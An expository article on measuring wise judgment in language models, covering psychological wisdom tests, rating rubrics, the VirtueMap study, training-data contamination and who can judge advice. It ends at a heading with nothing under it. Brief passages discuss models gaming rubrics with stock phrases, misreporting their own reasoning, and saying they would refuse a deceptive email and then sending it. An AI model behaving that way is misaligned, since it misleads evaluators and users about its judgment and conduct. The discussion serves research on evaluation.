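# Measuring wise judgment in language models: tests, ratings and checkable proxies

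## What counts as wise judgment and what a proxy for it must do

Wise judgment is sound judgment on problems that have no agreed correct answer, where values conflict, the future is uncertain and the choice affects other people. Examples are dividing an inheritance between children with unequal needs and deciding when to stop a medical treatment. Psychologists have studied how people handle these problems since about the 1980s. Researchers have since become interested in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people now bring the same problems to them.

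Researchers can test a model's arithmetic by comparing its answers with the correct ones. They can't do that for its answers about an inheritance dispute, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable substitute for a target they can't measure directly. Examples are how wise an answer seems to a reader and how often the model's predictions come true. How good a proxy is depends on what wise judgment consists of, and psychologists only partly agree on that.

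### The caregiving case

In an invented case, a 47-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job to care for her father, who had a stroke five weeks ago. She has a permanent post with a pension in a county planning office. If she resigns, the county will fill the post, and similar ones seldom open. She takes home $3,900 a month and has fixed costs of $2,700, and her $16,000 in savings would cover those costs for about six months without pay. Her employer grants up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave to staff with a seriously ill parent, but she does not know this.

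Her father is 76, a widower, and comes home from the rehabilitation ward in two weeks. He cannot yet dress or cook on his own. The ward's staff think there is about a 60% chance that, six months after the stroke, he will manage on three hours of help a day, and they will reassess him at three months. An agency would charge about $2,700 a month for that help, and his pension could cover $900 of it. Before the stroke he told both his children never to give up work for him, but since then he has said that he is afraid of strangers in the house. Nobody has asked him which matters more to him now.

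Her brother says he cannot help. He lives five hours away, works night shifts and has a two-year-old. He also fell out with their father years ago, and she suspects this is the real reason. He has not said whether he could contribute money. She includes all of this in her question except the leave.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, call problems like hers intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimization do not solve them. Some of the difficulty comes from the goals. Values can lack a common scale, as with a pension and an old man's fear of strangers. A choice can also change the preferences of the person who makes it, and a year of nursing her father may alter what the woman wants from work. Outcomes can also be hard to predict. People may be unable to list the possibilities, small differences at the start may grow into large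 ones, the process may itself change over time, or the situation may be unlike anything they have met before. The ward's 60% is a usable probability for one question, but nobody has a figure for what the year would do to her and her brother. Johnson and colleagues also include problems whose best solution would take too much computation to find.

### Three accounts of wisdom

The first large research programme on wisdom, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, treated it as a form of expertise. *Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) defines it as expert knowledge about how people plan, manage and understand a good life. Such an expert knows a great deal about how families cope with illness and how siblings fall out over it. She also knows that people rank values differently and that nobody can fully foresee how a life will go. Glück's textbook chapter, also titled *Wisdom*,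 concludes that when giving advice, a wise person therefore rarely just tells someone what to do, but listens, looks at the problem from several sides and suggests more than one approach.

Sternberg, in *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, emphasizes what people use their knowledge for. On his account, wise people apply their intelligence, creativity, common sense and knowledge, guided by ethical values, to reach a common good. They balance their own interests against those of the people close to them and of the wider community, over the short and the long term. They also balance three ways of dealing with their surroundings: adapting to them, changing them and leaving them for new ones. (The woman could take leave, arrange paid help at home, or resign and move in with her father.) The weights need not be equal and depend on how far each option serves the common good. Sternberg concedes that no agreed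 definition of the common good exists, so his theory leaves the hardest part of the woman's question open.

The third account concerns metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Johnson and colleagues observe that people have many rules of thumb for hard choices, and that these rules conflict. "Family comes first" implies that the woman should resign, while "never leave a job without another to go to" implies that she should stay. On this account, wisdom lies largely in managing such rules, which means finding the information needed to apply them, choosing between them when they clash, and checking that the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues call the skills involved perspectival metacognition. These include seeing the limits of one's knowledge, seeking and weighing other viewpoints, and fitting a strategy to its context. In their example, a leading cardiologist realizes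 that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether the patient is so unusual that the colleague's expertise does not apply, and finally adopts the colleague's view.

In all of these accounts, a wise person recognizes what she cannot know, considers more than one point of view and attends to circumstances. The accounts differ on what chiefly makes her wise. For Baltes and Staudinger it is knowledge of life, and someone who knew nothing of illness or families could hardly be wise about them, however carefully she reflected. For Johnson and colleagues, such knowledge still needs to be managed. The difference matters for language models because developers train them on an enormous amount of writing about life, so a test of knowledge would favour them. Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, consider perspectival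 metacognition the main weakness of current systems, a view that rests mostly on studies of models from 2025 and earlier.

### Whether concern for others is part of wisdom

Sternberg includes the common good in his definition of wisdom. Baltes and Staudinger also include it, and they accept that values differ without treating all values as equally good. In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field and concluded that the various approaches converge on metacognition with a moral grounding.

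Johnson and colleagues agree that there is more to wisdom than metacognition, but they also suggest that concern for others may follow from good reasoning alone. People who deal with the same partners repeatedly, or whose reputation is at stake, often do best for themselves by putting the common good first. This argument has some force for a daughter and a brother who will know each other for another thirty years. It has much less for an adviser who will never hear from either of them again, as is the case for many chatbots. Studying other people's viewpoints carefully also doesn't guarantee concern for them, since a skilled swindler does the same.

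Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, tests whether a quality is a component of wisdom by asking whether a person could be wise without it, whether a person could have it and not be wise, and whether more of it would make the person wiser. For moral grounding she answers no, yes and probably yes, so she counts it as necessary but not sufficient.

Glück would also include empathy and the ability to regulate one's emotions, but researchers disagree about these. In a 2010 survey that she cites, 30 wisdom experts rated the importance of 47 characteristics on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge came first with 8.8, while empathy scored 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0. The 2020 model leaves out empathy and emotional regulation because, in Glück's view, it keeps only what nearly everyone accepts. *The Intelligent Attitude*,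 an article on what intelligence tests miss, describes a model in which concern for others instead affects how far a person's knowledge and reflection turn into wise behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the status of empathy among the field's unresolved questions. Someone who evaluates advice can leave the definition open, but cannot assume that a test of humility and perspective-taking also tests whether the adviser cares what happens to the father.

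### Two answers to the woman's question

The lack of an answer key does not make all answers equally good. Suppose the chatbot replies:

> There is no single right answer here, and I'd be wary of anyone who claimed to have one. You, your father and your brother each see something true from where you stand. Your brother's distance may be a form of grief. None of us can know what the coming year will bring, but you can't get back time with a parent the way you can rebuild a career. I hope you'll be gentle with yourself and listen to what your heart has already decided. You will find peace with it.

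Or suppose it replies:

> I wouldn't resign yet. I'd ask your employer this week whether you can take unpaid leave. Three months would cost you about half your savings, and by then the ward will have assessed your father again. I'd also ask him what he wants now, because he has told you two different things. If he ends up needing three hours of help a day, the bill after his pension is $1,800 a month. You have about $1,200 to spare, so I'd ask your brother for the other $600 and not for his time. If your father needs someone all day, resigning may turn out to be right. Is there anyone he already knows who could sit with him?

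The first answer admits uncertainty and refers to everyone's point of view, which all three accounts mention as marks of wisdom. But it nudges the woman towards the one step she cannot easily undo, relying on a maxim that is false in her case because jobs like hers seldom become available. It does not address the money or her father's wishes, and its remark about the brother is a guess.

The second answer finds an option she had missed, postpones the irreversible choice until better information arrives, and says what would change the advice. It does not sound especially wise, and a rater who had learned that wise people rarely tell others what to do might mark it down for its first three words. A sensible adviser might still prefer another plan, such as starting with paid help at once to spare her savings. But the first answer's faults remain whichever plan is best, and a useful proxy should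 detect them.

### What a proxy must do

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. A count of phrases such as "none of us can know" would have very little of it, as the first answer shows. The construct validity of the wisdom tests that psychologists give to people is also unsettled. Glück reasons that wisdom should be unrelated to age in most people, with a small group peaking in early old age, and she reports that she has not yet seen a measure with that pattern. She admits that the check is partly circular, because the prediction comes from theories of wisdom.

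A single wisdom score may also combine skills that are distinct. *Wisdom reconsidered*, a preprint, followed 499 North American adults for a year and asked them how much they had used four skills in their own bad experiences: humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, perspective-taking and the search for compromise. A statistical model that treated the skills as linked but distinct fitted the answers better than models that traced them to a common underlying trait. The answers are self-reports, and the result may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason to look at the separate scores as well as the average.

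Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not merely measure some other quality, such as general capability. In the Berlin group's test, trained raters score spoken answers to life problems against set criteria. According to Glück, people who do well on it also tend to be more intelligent. This is a bigger concern for language models, because a more capable model writes more fluent and better-informed answers to almost any question, which could by itself raise its wisdom score.

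Predictive validity is evidence that a test score predicts later results that matter. Some such evidence exists for people. Grossmann and Weststrate's *Navigating the Unknown* reviews studies that link the processes of wise reasoning with emotional balance, better relationships, cooperation and less polarization, though these links do not hold under all conditions. For a chatbot, the corresponding evidence would be that people who act on its high-scoring advice fare better than those who act on its low-scoring advice.

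Developers also train models on proxies, which requires more of a proxy than measurement does. In preference training, they train a model to produce answers that human raters, or a model imitating those raters, score highly. Glück's third question then becomes the important one. She notes that wise people are more grateful than others, so a gratitude score would identify them somewhat better than chance, but she doubts that making people more grateful would make them wiser. Ratings of advice could have the same limitation. If so, they would gradually stop tracking wisdom under heavy training.

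### Three kinds of proxy

Ratings of the reasoning come closest to how psychologists test people. Johnson and colleagues propose giving models new and detailed dilemmas and having human raters score the answers on criteria fixed in advance, or having other models do so if their scores agree with the human ones. A rater can examine how an answer reaches its conclusion, which Johnson and colleagues think any evaluation of wisdom must do. But the rater has only the words to go on, and they warn that an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Glück, who has studied wisdom for more than twenty years, writes that she could produce a response to a life problem that would probably score as wise, but that she still sometimes yells and slams doors. The first answer above is a chatbot's equivalent failure, because it sounds wise but gives bad advice.

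Some scores need no rater, because researchers can check them against events or by comparing answers. These include calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), forecasting accuracy, and consistency when a question is reworded. A researcher could ask a model how likely the father is to manage on three hours of help a day, then check what happened six months after the stroke. One forecast would show little, but a thousand would show whether outcomes the model gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. The researcher could also present the same facts as the brother would tell them and see whether the verdict changes. Johnson and colleagues regard calibration as far more tractable than the skills they care about, but too narrow to capture everyday problems. A model could forecast the father's recovery accurately and still give the woman bad advice,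 such as to resign tomorrow.

The woman herself cares about results in people's lives. A researcher could call her a year later and ask whether she has work and savings, how her father is, whether she and her brother are speaking, and whether she regrets her choice. Johnson and colleagues hold that no prior testing can replace contact with the real world. But luck also affects these results. On the ward's figures, the father has about a four in ten chance of still needing more than three hours of help a day, however sound the advice was, so only a comparison across many people who received different advice can separate the effect of the advice from luck. Even then, someone has to decide whether a saved pension counts for more than a father who was less afraid. And if the woman's values have changed over the year, she will judge whether she is content by different preferences from those she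 had when she asked.

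## Psychological tests of wisdom given to language models

One way to look for wise judgment in a language model is to give it the wisdom tests that psychologists give to people. In performance tests, people talk through a difficult problem and trained raters score what they say, while in self-report tests, people rate statements about themselves. Psychologists designed both types for people, and parts of them make little sense when a program takes the test.

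### The Berlin procedure

The Max Planck group in Berlin, which defined wisdom as expert knowledge about life, developed a widely used performance test. *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) describes how to run it. An interviewer first teaches the participant to think aloud, so that the researchers can hear how she reaches her conclusions. As practice, she multiplies 24 by 36, names 20 animals and recalls every turn she took on her way to the laboratory. If she falls silent for ten seconds, the interviewer asks her to go on. She then practises on two tasks that have no correct answer, planning a special dinner for eight and a move to another city.

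The main task is a vignette, a short description of an invented person with a decision to make. One vignette, which is close to the caregiving case, is about Joyce, a 60-year-old widow. She has just earned a degree in business management and opened her own business when she hears that her son has been left with two small children to care for. She can give up the business and live with him, or help him pay for child care. The participant plans what Joyce should do and consider over the next two to five years, and mentions any other information needed. The interviewer never supplies that information, because the researchers only want to see what the participant thinks to ask. Afterwards the interviewer asks which missing fact mattered most, what advice the participant would give Joyce, and whose point of view the participant took when making the plan.

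Staff transcribe the recording word for word and count the words so that the researchers can see how answer quality relates to length. Raters then compare the transcript with an ideal response on five criteria, using a scale from 1 to 7.

Two of the criteria, factual and procedural knowledge, apply to any expertise. Factual knowledge covers human nature, the usual course of events such as starting a family or looking for a job, and how institutions work. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to handle a life problem, including weighing the pros and cons of each option, settling on goals before means, keeping alternatives ready, and knowing whom to consult and when to offer advice. Staudinger and colleagues consider both necessary for wisdom but not sufficient.

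Baltes and Staudinger regard the remaining three criteria as more specific to wisdom. Life-span contextualism means considering a problem in light of the person's age, historical period, culture and personal history. Work and family may conflict at 30 but not at 50. Value relativism means recognizing that people's values and goals differ, and reasoning from the values of the person who has the problem. The last criterion, recognizing and managing uncertainty, is based on the ideas that human reasoning is fallible, that people see only part of reality and that nobody can fully know the future. An answer that admits this uncertainty but offers no way of dealing with it earns only part of the credit.

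Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each. Even clinical psychologists, who work on other people's problems for a living, averaged only 3.8 across two studies. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) gave a Berlin problem to 47 Austrians whom others had nominated as particularly wise, who averaged 3.17, and to a comparison group of the same size, which averaged 2.62.

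Researchers can easily give a chatbot the same vignette they give people, but the test is then somewhat different. The model needs no practice in thinking aloud, and it produces a finished text instead of spoken thoughts. It can also list twenty considerations where a person might think of six. The Berlin raters look for rich and varied knowledge, so they may give a model a higher score just for listing more considerations.

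### The caregiving answers on the Berlin criteria

A rater could use these criteria to score both answers to the woman's question, the consoling one that told her to listen to her heart and the practical one that told her not to resign yet. The scores below are illustrative, and a trained panel might well differ by a point or more on any of them.

| Criterion | Consoling answer | Practical answer |
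|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 2. One remark about grief, nothing on strokes, care or money | 4. Knows about leave and works out the cost of care, but has little on what caring does to people |
| Procedural knowledge | 1. Offers no step to take | 6. Puts the steps in order, says whom to ask and allows for a change of plan |
| Life-span contextualism | 2. Contrasts time with a parent and a career in general terms | 3. Uses the date of the father's next assessment, but ignores her age and the family's past |
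| Value relativism | 4. Acknowledges three points of view, then ranks parent above career for her | 4. Asks what the father wants now, but never asks what she wants |
| Uncertainty | 3. Admits it, then promises her peace | 5. Delays the step she can't undo and says what would change the advice |
| Average | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The practical answer scores higher on the Berlin criteria, mainly because of a five-point gap in procedural knowledge. The criteria therefore penalise the worst fault of the consoling answer, which is that it gives the woman nothing to do. They are less certain to penalise its mistake about rebuilding a career, which a rater looking for general insight into life might accept.

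Neither answer counts as wise by the Berlin standard. The practical answer loses points partly because it is short. It does not mention that she is 47, that her brother has a two-year-old or that he and his father fell out. Discussing these details would raise a Berlin participant's score, but an adviser might reasonably leave out whatever doesn't affect the decision. Adding a paragraph on how expectations of daughters have changed since her father was young could raise the consoling answer's score without improving its bad advice. Since models can easily write longer answers, anyone who runs this test on them should compare answers of similar length.

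### Answers to advice-column letters

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tests wisdom using real conflicts. His participants read letters to Dear Abby, an American advice column, or newspaper reports of disputes between groups. An interviewer asks what they think will happen next, why, and what should be done. Trained coders then score the transcripts on recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, seeing that the situation may change, considering several perspectives, searching for a compromise and seeking a resolution.

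In the handbook chapter *Wise reasoning*, Oakes, Brienza and colleagues discuss a letter from a woman whose husband insists on showing political news clips to their guests. She believes the guests are too polite to object. Oakes and colleagues think she would reason wisely if she recognized that she doesn't fully know her husband's motives, allowed that he may not always behave like this, and looked for an arrangement that suited both him and the guests. They stress that these principles don't lead to only one solution. An answer that favours a politics-free evening could therefore score as well as one that favours letting him show the clips.

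Grossmann's coders give no separate marks for knowledge, so the overall gap between the two caregiving answers would be narrower than on the Berlin criteria and might disappear. The consoling answer has one sentence that shows humility ("None of us can know") and another that addresses perspectives, so it would score on both. The practical answer would do better on compromise and on the possibility of change.

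Grossmann tried his method on chatbots in 2024, when the science writer David Robson asked him to for a BBC article. Robson reports in *Dear AI* that Grossmann wrote prompts based on the Dear Abby letters and put them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three research assistants scored the answers, giving up to three points for each dimension.

One letter came from a newly married woman whose husband wanted her to go to bed whenever he did. GPT-4 answered that the outcome would depend on how well the couple communicated and respected each other's needs. It suggested that they agree on a bedtime or accept different ones, and see a counsellor if talking failed. The assistants gave it two points out of three each for recognizing possible change, for compromise and for predicting a resolution, but zero for intellectual humility and for considering different perspectives. In the passages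 Robson quotes, GPT-4 called the husband's behaviour controlling and unhealthy after hearing only from his wife, which may explain the zeros.

Robson writes that this pattern was fairly typical of both models on all the letters. Grossmann's impression was that the systems could seem better than people on several dimensions, but not on humility. He also called the analysis "quick and dirty", and no group of people answered exactly the same prompts for comparison. Developers have replaced both models several times since, so the two zeros don't show how current systems would score. A line in the prompt asking the model to admit what it doesn't know and to mention the husband's side would probably raise both scores but might not change the advice to the wife at all.

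### Self-report scales

Rating interviews is laborious, so many psychologists use questionnaires instead. Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 statements covering cognitive, reflective and affective dimensions. The cognitive dimension measures willingness to think deeply, which respondents can show by disagreeing that nearly everyone is either honest or crooked. The reflective dimension measures whether they look at matters from several sides, and the affective dimension measures compassion.

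The San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE) is shorter. *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)*, which used the scale in a study of a mental-health app, lists its 24 items under six headings: social advising, decisiveness, emotional regulation, insight, prosocial behaviour and tolerance for divergent values. In that study, the items on prosocial behaviour correlated weakly with one another. Their internal consistency was 0.45, and researchers usually want about 0.7.

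Brienza and colleagues developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale because people's general statements about themselves are too prone to self-flattery and faulty memory. Participants recall a recent conflict with another person and reconstruct when and where it happened and what they thought and felt, before answering questions about how they reasoned. Oakes and colleagues, who include Brienza, report that scores on this scale were unrelated or inversely related to the tendency to present oneself favourably, whereas scores on general questionnaires were affected by that tendency.

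These measures agree only weakly with one another. Glück and colleagues compared the Berlin test with Ardelt's scale and two other questionnaires, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory. The Berlin score correlated with the three questionnaires at 0.23, 0.25 and 0.30, so it shares only 5% to 9% of its variation with each. Ardelt's scale and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale correlated with each other at only 0.26. Glück and colleagues also looked for common factors behind all the scores and found three, which mostly matched three of the tests and were largely unrelated.

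Some of this weakness is measurement error, since the Berlin raters did not always agree. Some of it probably arises because the questionnaires mostly concern a person's own life, while the Berlin test concerns a stranger's. All four did distinguish the people nominated as wise from the rest, although the Berlin difference became borderline once Glück and colleagues controlled for education and vocabulary. Each test may therefore detect something relevant, but a developer who called a model wise based on one test could easily have got a different result from another.

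Self-report has further problems when models do it. Many statements assume a life history, such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life" from the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale starts with a memory of a conflict, which a model would have to make up. Other statements could be true of a model, such as that it always tries to look at all sides of a problem, but its agreement would be poor evidence that they are. A person can recall how she has behaved, however selectively, while a model usually has no record of its past conversations. It may repeat how people describe themselves in its training text, or how its developers trained it to describe itself. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which models misjudged their own capabilities and gave inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning.

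High scores on self-report wisdom tests are ambiguous even among people, because, as Glück and colleagues point out, truly wise people are unlikely to declare themselves wise and may therefore score lower than others. A developer could raise or lower a model's score by training it to sound confident or modest, without changing any advice it gives. Researchers also have little need to ask a model about itself. They can give it a thousand dilemmas in an afternoon, which they couldn't do with a person, and count how often it considers more than one side.

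### The virtue profiles

Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, present VirtueMap, a test in which a person or model ranks five possible responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas from most to least ethically preferable. The test uses neither raters nor self-description. In one dilemma, a colleague asks you to keep quiet about a spreadsheet error he made in a report that management has already praised. The responses range from reporting the error at once to leaving the report unchanged.

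Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos score each ranking for five virtues taken from Aristotle: practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. For every dilemma and virtue, they proposed an order of the responses from most to least expressive of that virtue. They kept an order only if more than 100 people had judged it and at least 95% had confirmed it.

Each response gets from 5 points for first place to 1 point for last, once in the model's ranking and once in the key. The score is the sum of the five products of these paired numbers. Identical rankings give 55 and exactly reversed ones give 35, which a formula converts to 100 and 0. On this scale, a random ranking would average 50, and swapping two neighbouring responses in a perfect ranking lowers the score by 5 points.

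Nine families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, completed the full questionnaire 44 times in all. Practical wisdom had the highest average of the five virtues, at 90.4, with family averages ranging from 87.4 for Llama to 93.4 for Qwen, a family of Chinese models. The other four virtues averaged between 76.9 for temperance and 82.3 for truthfulness.

An average of 90.4 means that the models typically came within two such swaps of the key. This looks like a ceiling effect, in which a test is so easy that nearly everyone scores close to the top and good performance can't be distinguished from very good. The key gives some reason to think the test is this easy. In five of the seven practical wisdom dilemmas, it ranks the same middle response first, the most forceful response fourth and the most passive last. In the spreadsheet case, the middle response is to help correct the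 mistake and tell others about it in a way that minimizes blame. Someone who applied the same ranking order to all seven dilemmas without reading them would score 95.7, higher than any of the models.

The models could not have gotten high scores by favoring a position in the list, because the options appeared in random order, but they could have done so by always choosing the moderate option. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos connect the scores with language models' tendency to choose balanced responses. Balance is often sensible, but a wise person also knows when it isn't. If engineers were going to use the faulty spreadsheet the next morning to set the load on a bridge, the forceful response would be the right one. None of the seven dilemmas tests whether a model would recognize such a case.

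The prompt also told the models not to explain their answers, so the score doesn't show how they reasoned. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos describe the profiles as patterns of response under one procedure and deny that the profiles show virtue in a model. They also concede that people shown a proposed order may be inclined to confirm it.

### New scenarios and the model's own conduct

The dilemmas that Johnson and colleagues want to write for models would contain far more detail than the human tests, because wisdom depends on context. The vignette about Joyce is only a few lines long and leaves out whether her business makes money, how old the children are and whether her son wants her to live with him. With so little detail, almost any sensible general advice fits. The caregiving case includes sums, dates and a job market, which an answer can get wrong.

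They would also include problems that models may face themselves as they begin to act on people's behalf, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Suppose the woman has given an assistant access to her email and asks it to tell her brother that their father is in a worse state than he really is, so that her brother will send money. The assistant has to consider her exhaustion, her brother's claim to the truth, and what will happen between them if he finds out.

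Oakes and colleagues report that participants reasoned more wisely about a betrayal suffered by a close friend than about one they suffered themselves. This is a reason to test a model's judgment about its own choices separately. All the letters and vignettes that researchers have borrowed from psychology concern somebody else's trouble, so a model that handles them well might still handle its own choices badly. A model could also explain why it would refuse to send an email and then send it, so a researcher could give it a simulated mailbox and see what it does instead of relying on a written answer.

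### Whether the tests are in the training data

Johnson and colleagues point out that psychologists' tasks appear in models' training data. Newspapers printed Dear Abby's letters with her replies, and the Berlin manual contains the vignettes, a description of an ideal response on each criterion and practice transcripts for raters. Participants in the Berlin studies know neither the criteria nor that the test concerns wisdom, but a model may have read the manual and the Dear Abby columns, so its high score could come from memory.

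The usual remedy, which Johnson and colleagues recommend, is to write problems that have the same structure as the published ones but look different. The caregiving case and Joyce's are roughly such a pair, since in both a woman has to choose between work she values and a relative who needs care. New problems prevent a model from reciting a remembered answer, but it can still use a remembered rubric. A model that has learned that wise answers mention uncertainty, stages of life and differing values can mention them in response to any letter.

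Knowing the rubric is arguably not cheating. Someone who learned from the Berlin manual to ask what other people value, and then did so, would be wiser for it. Knowing what is wanted also doesn't guarantee a good score, at least in people. Glück and colleagues cite an experiment in which some participants did worse when told to give a wise response. The concern with a model is that it might insert the right phrases without changing its advice.

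Researchers could check for this by showing the model the rubric in half of the runs and measuring how far the score rises. A large rise would mean that the test is sensitive to coaching. They could also change a fact that should change the advice. For example, if jobs like the woman's came up every month, resigning would be much less risky, and the consoling answer's remark about rebuilding a career would be true. A model that gave the same advice in both versions would be taking little account of her situation, whatever its score.

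### Showing wise reasoning and using it

In Robson's article, Grossmann says that producing something that resembles wise reasoning is very different from using it. Johnson and colleagues say that training usually rewards a model's output without regard to the process behind it. They expect that a system trained this way would often make the decisions a wise human would make without being metacognitively wise. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it reasoned wisely, since that reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

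The objection that a model is imitating wisdom matters less to someone who only wants advice. Sound practical advice is no less useful to them if the model produced it by imitation. Human tests have the same limit, since they are also scored only on words.

Whether a model is imitating wise answers matters more when someone uses its score to predict what it will do next. An imitator will probably do well on problems like those many sensible people have written about, such as care for ageing parents, but it may do badly on others. Nobody can tell from a score on familiar problems when that will happen.

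People's wise reasoning is hard to predict from one occasion to the next. Oakes and colleagues describe a study in which people nominated as wise were interviewed on different days about difficult experiences. Their scores on one day correlated at only about 0.30 with their scores on another. In a nine-day diary study of adults in Berlin, the correlation was about 0.20. A model can give consistent answers to the same seven dilemmas, as the models in the VirtueMap study did, and still vary as much as people do when the problems change. A researcher would need to test a model on many different scenarios, including some unlike anything in the published tests, before using its average score to predict its next answer.

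## Who is able to judge whether advice is wise

Most wisdom tests rely on a trained person or another language model to judge how good an answer is. The scores are only as good as these judges, and one argument implies that nobody can ever show that the judges are good enough.

### The regress argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Only wise people can recognize wise advice.
2. Nobody can identify wise people without a test of wisdom.
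3. Nobody can show that a test of wisdom works except by comparing its results with the verdicts of wise people.

A researcher needs a test to certify a panel of raters, but to certify the test she needs a panel she has already certified. She has no starting point, so she can't certify any panel. Some panels may still be competent, but nobody could know which.

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, so someone may recognize wise advice without being wise enough to give it. In the caregiving case, someone who could not have written the practical answer can still check its sums and compare the consoling answer's claim about careers with what the woman wrote. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* relies on this difference. The paper trains a model on experts' ratings of arguments, partly because writing exemplary reasoning demands much more of an expert than rating it.

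Omissions are harder to judge. A reader who has never heard of unpaid family leave would notice that the consoling answer leaves it out only if she had also read the practical one. Comparing two answers therefore takes less knowledge than scoring one alone. Even when comparing, a rater may think advice is a blunder when it is better than anything she would have thought of, especially if it goes against her convictions. The premise is plausible for the very best advice but false for much of the rest.

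The second premise treats wisdom as something a person either has or lacks. Johnson and colleagues reject the idea that it belongs to a rare elite, since most people are sometimes wise and sometimes foolish. If they are right, a researcher only needs people skilled enough to judge the answers in front of them, and can find some evidence of that skill in their reputations and past decisions.

She can also check raters without consulting anyone wise. She could damage the practical answer, for example by getting the cost of care wrong or by telling the woman to resign before she asks about leave, and see whether raters prefer the original. Those who don't are missing something. Early thermometer makers similarly had no certified thermometer to check theirs against, so they compared their instruments with one another and with events such as the melting of ice. Advice offers fewer fixed points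 than temperature does, so the regress argument still has some force. A researcher can show that a panel detects certain faults, but she can't show in the same way that it would pick the wisest of several sound answers.

### Candidates for the panel

Credentialed professionals know facts that other raters don't. A stroke nurse knows how much patients usually recover between three and six months after a stroke, and a benefits adviser knows whether the county must keep the woman's job open while she is on leave. But the nurse may know nothing about pensions, so a researcher would probably need several professions to cover a question like the woman's. Neither the nurse nor the adviser has a qualification in weighing a pension against an old man's fear of strangers. Researchers could test professionals' competence by checking whether they catch planted errors in their own field more often than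 other educated people do.

People nominated as wise have a broader kind of recommendation, because it comes from others who have seen how they live. The nominees tested by Glück and colleagues scored higher on wisdom tests, but those tests measured their own thinking, not their ability to rate other people's answers. A direct check would have nominees and a comparison group judge the same pairs of sound and damaged answers.

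Raters also need to understand the adviser's situation. The practical answer deserves credit for raising leave, which the woman did not mention, and neither answer deserves blame for not knowing whether her brother has money to spare. Someone who has worked on a helpline would probably make such allowances out of habit. To judge a chatbot, the rater should also have read the whole conversation and know whether the model could look anything up. A researcher can test whether raters judge the advice or the outcome by telling half of them that the father recovered and the other half that he did not. Competent raters should give the same score in either case, because the advice is the same.

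The woman knows her family and her own values better than any panel. But people seem to apply different standards to their own troubles. *The Wisdom in Virtue* reports two studies with 623 participants, who endorsed strategies such as intellectual humility and taking an outsider's view more strongly for other people's conflicts than for their own. Those who cared a great deal about pursuing ideals and contributing to others endorsed the strategies about equally in both cases. The woman might therefore resent advice to consider her brother's side, yet approve of it if a friend had received it. She would be a more convincing judge if she rated advice the same whether it was for her or for a stranger in her position.

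Averaging the ratings of a large panel of ordinary people evens out individual quirks but not mistakes that most members share. One such mistake could be a weakness for warm and fluent prose, which is a concern in experiments that compare AI advice with human advice. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) compared crowd workers' average ratings of arguments with experts' ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was at most 0.21 for posts from debate forums, but between 0.42 and 0.53 for posts from question-and-answer forums. Answers to questions resemble advice more than debate posts do, which is mildly encouraging for lay panels. A panel could show its competence by ranking sound answers above damaged ones and by matching the ranking of a separately recruited panel.

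### Order effects in philosophers

Ethicists' verdicts on problems in which values conflict may be no more stable than other people's, even though ethicists study such problems professionally. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave hypothetical cases in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some of the cases concerned the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order shifted the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts, although it has no bearing on which act is worse. It also influenced whether the philosophers afterwards endorsed the general principles behind the cases.

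In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that might make philosophers' judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of cases. They used the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one other person, and a choice between two programmes against a disease, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order and wording. The effects were also no smaller among participants who already knew the trolley problem, who reported a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on the issue.

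Philosophers' judgments on these cases were about as unstable as everyone else's. The cases were short and artificial, and participants had to give verdicts, whereas philosophers train mainly in making and criticizing arguments. Ethicists may therefore be better at judging the reasons in an answer than its conclusion. A researcher who wants them on a panel can shuffle the answers for each rater and measure how much the scores change.

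### What rater agreement shows

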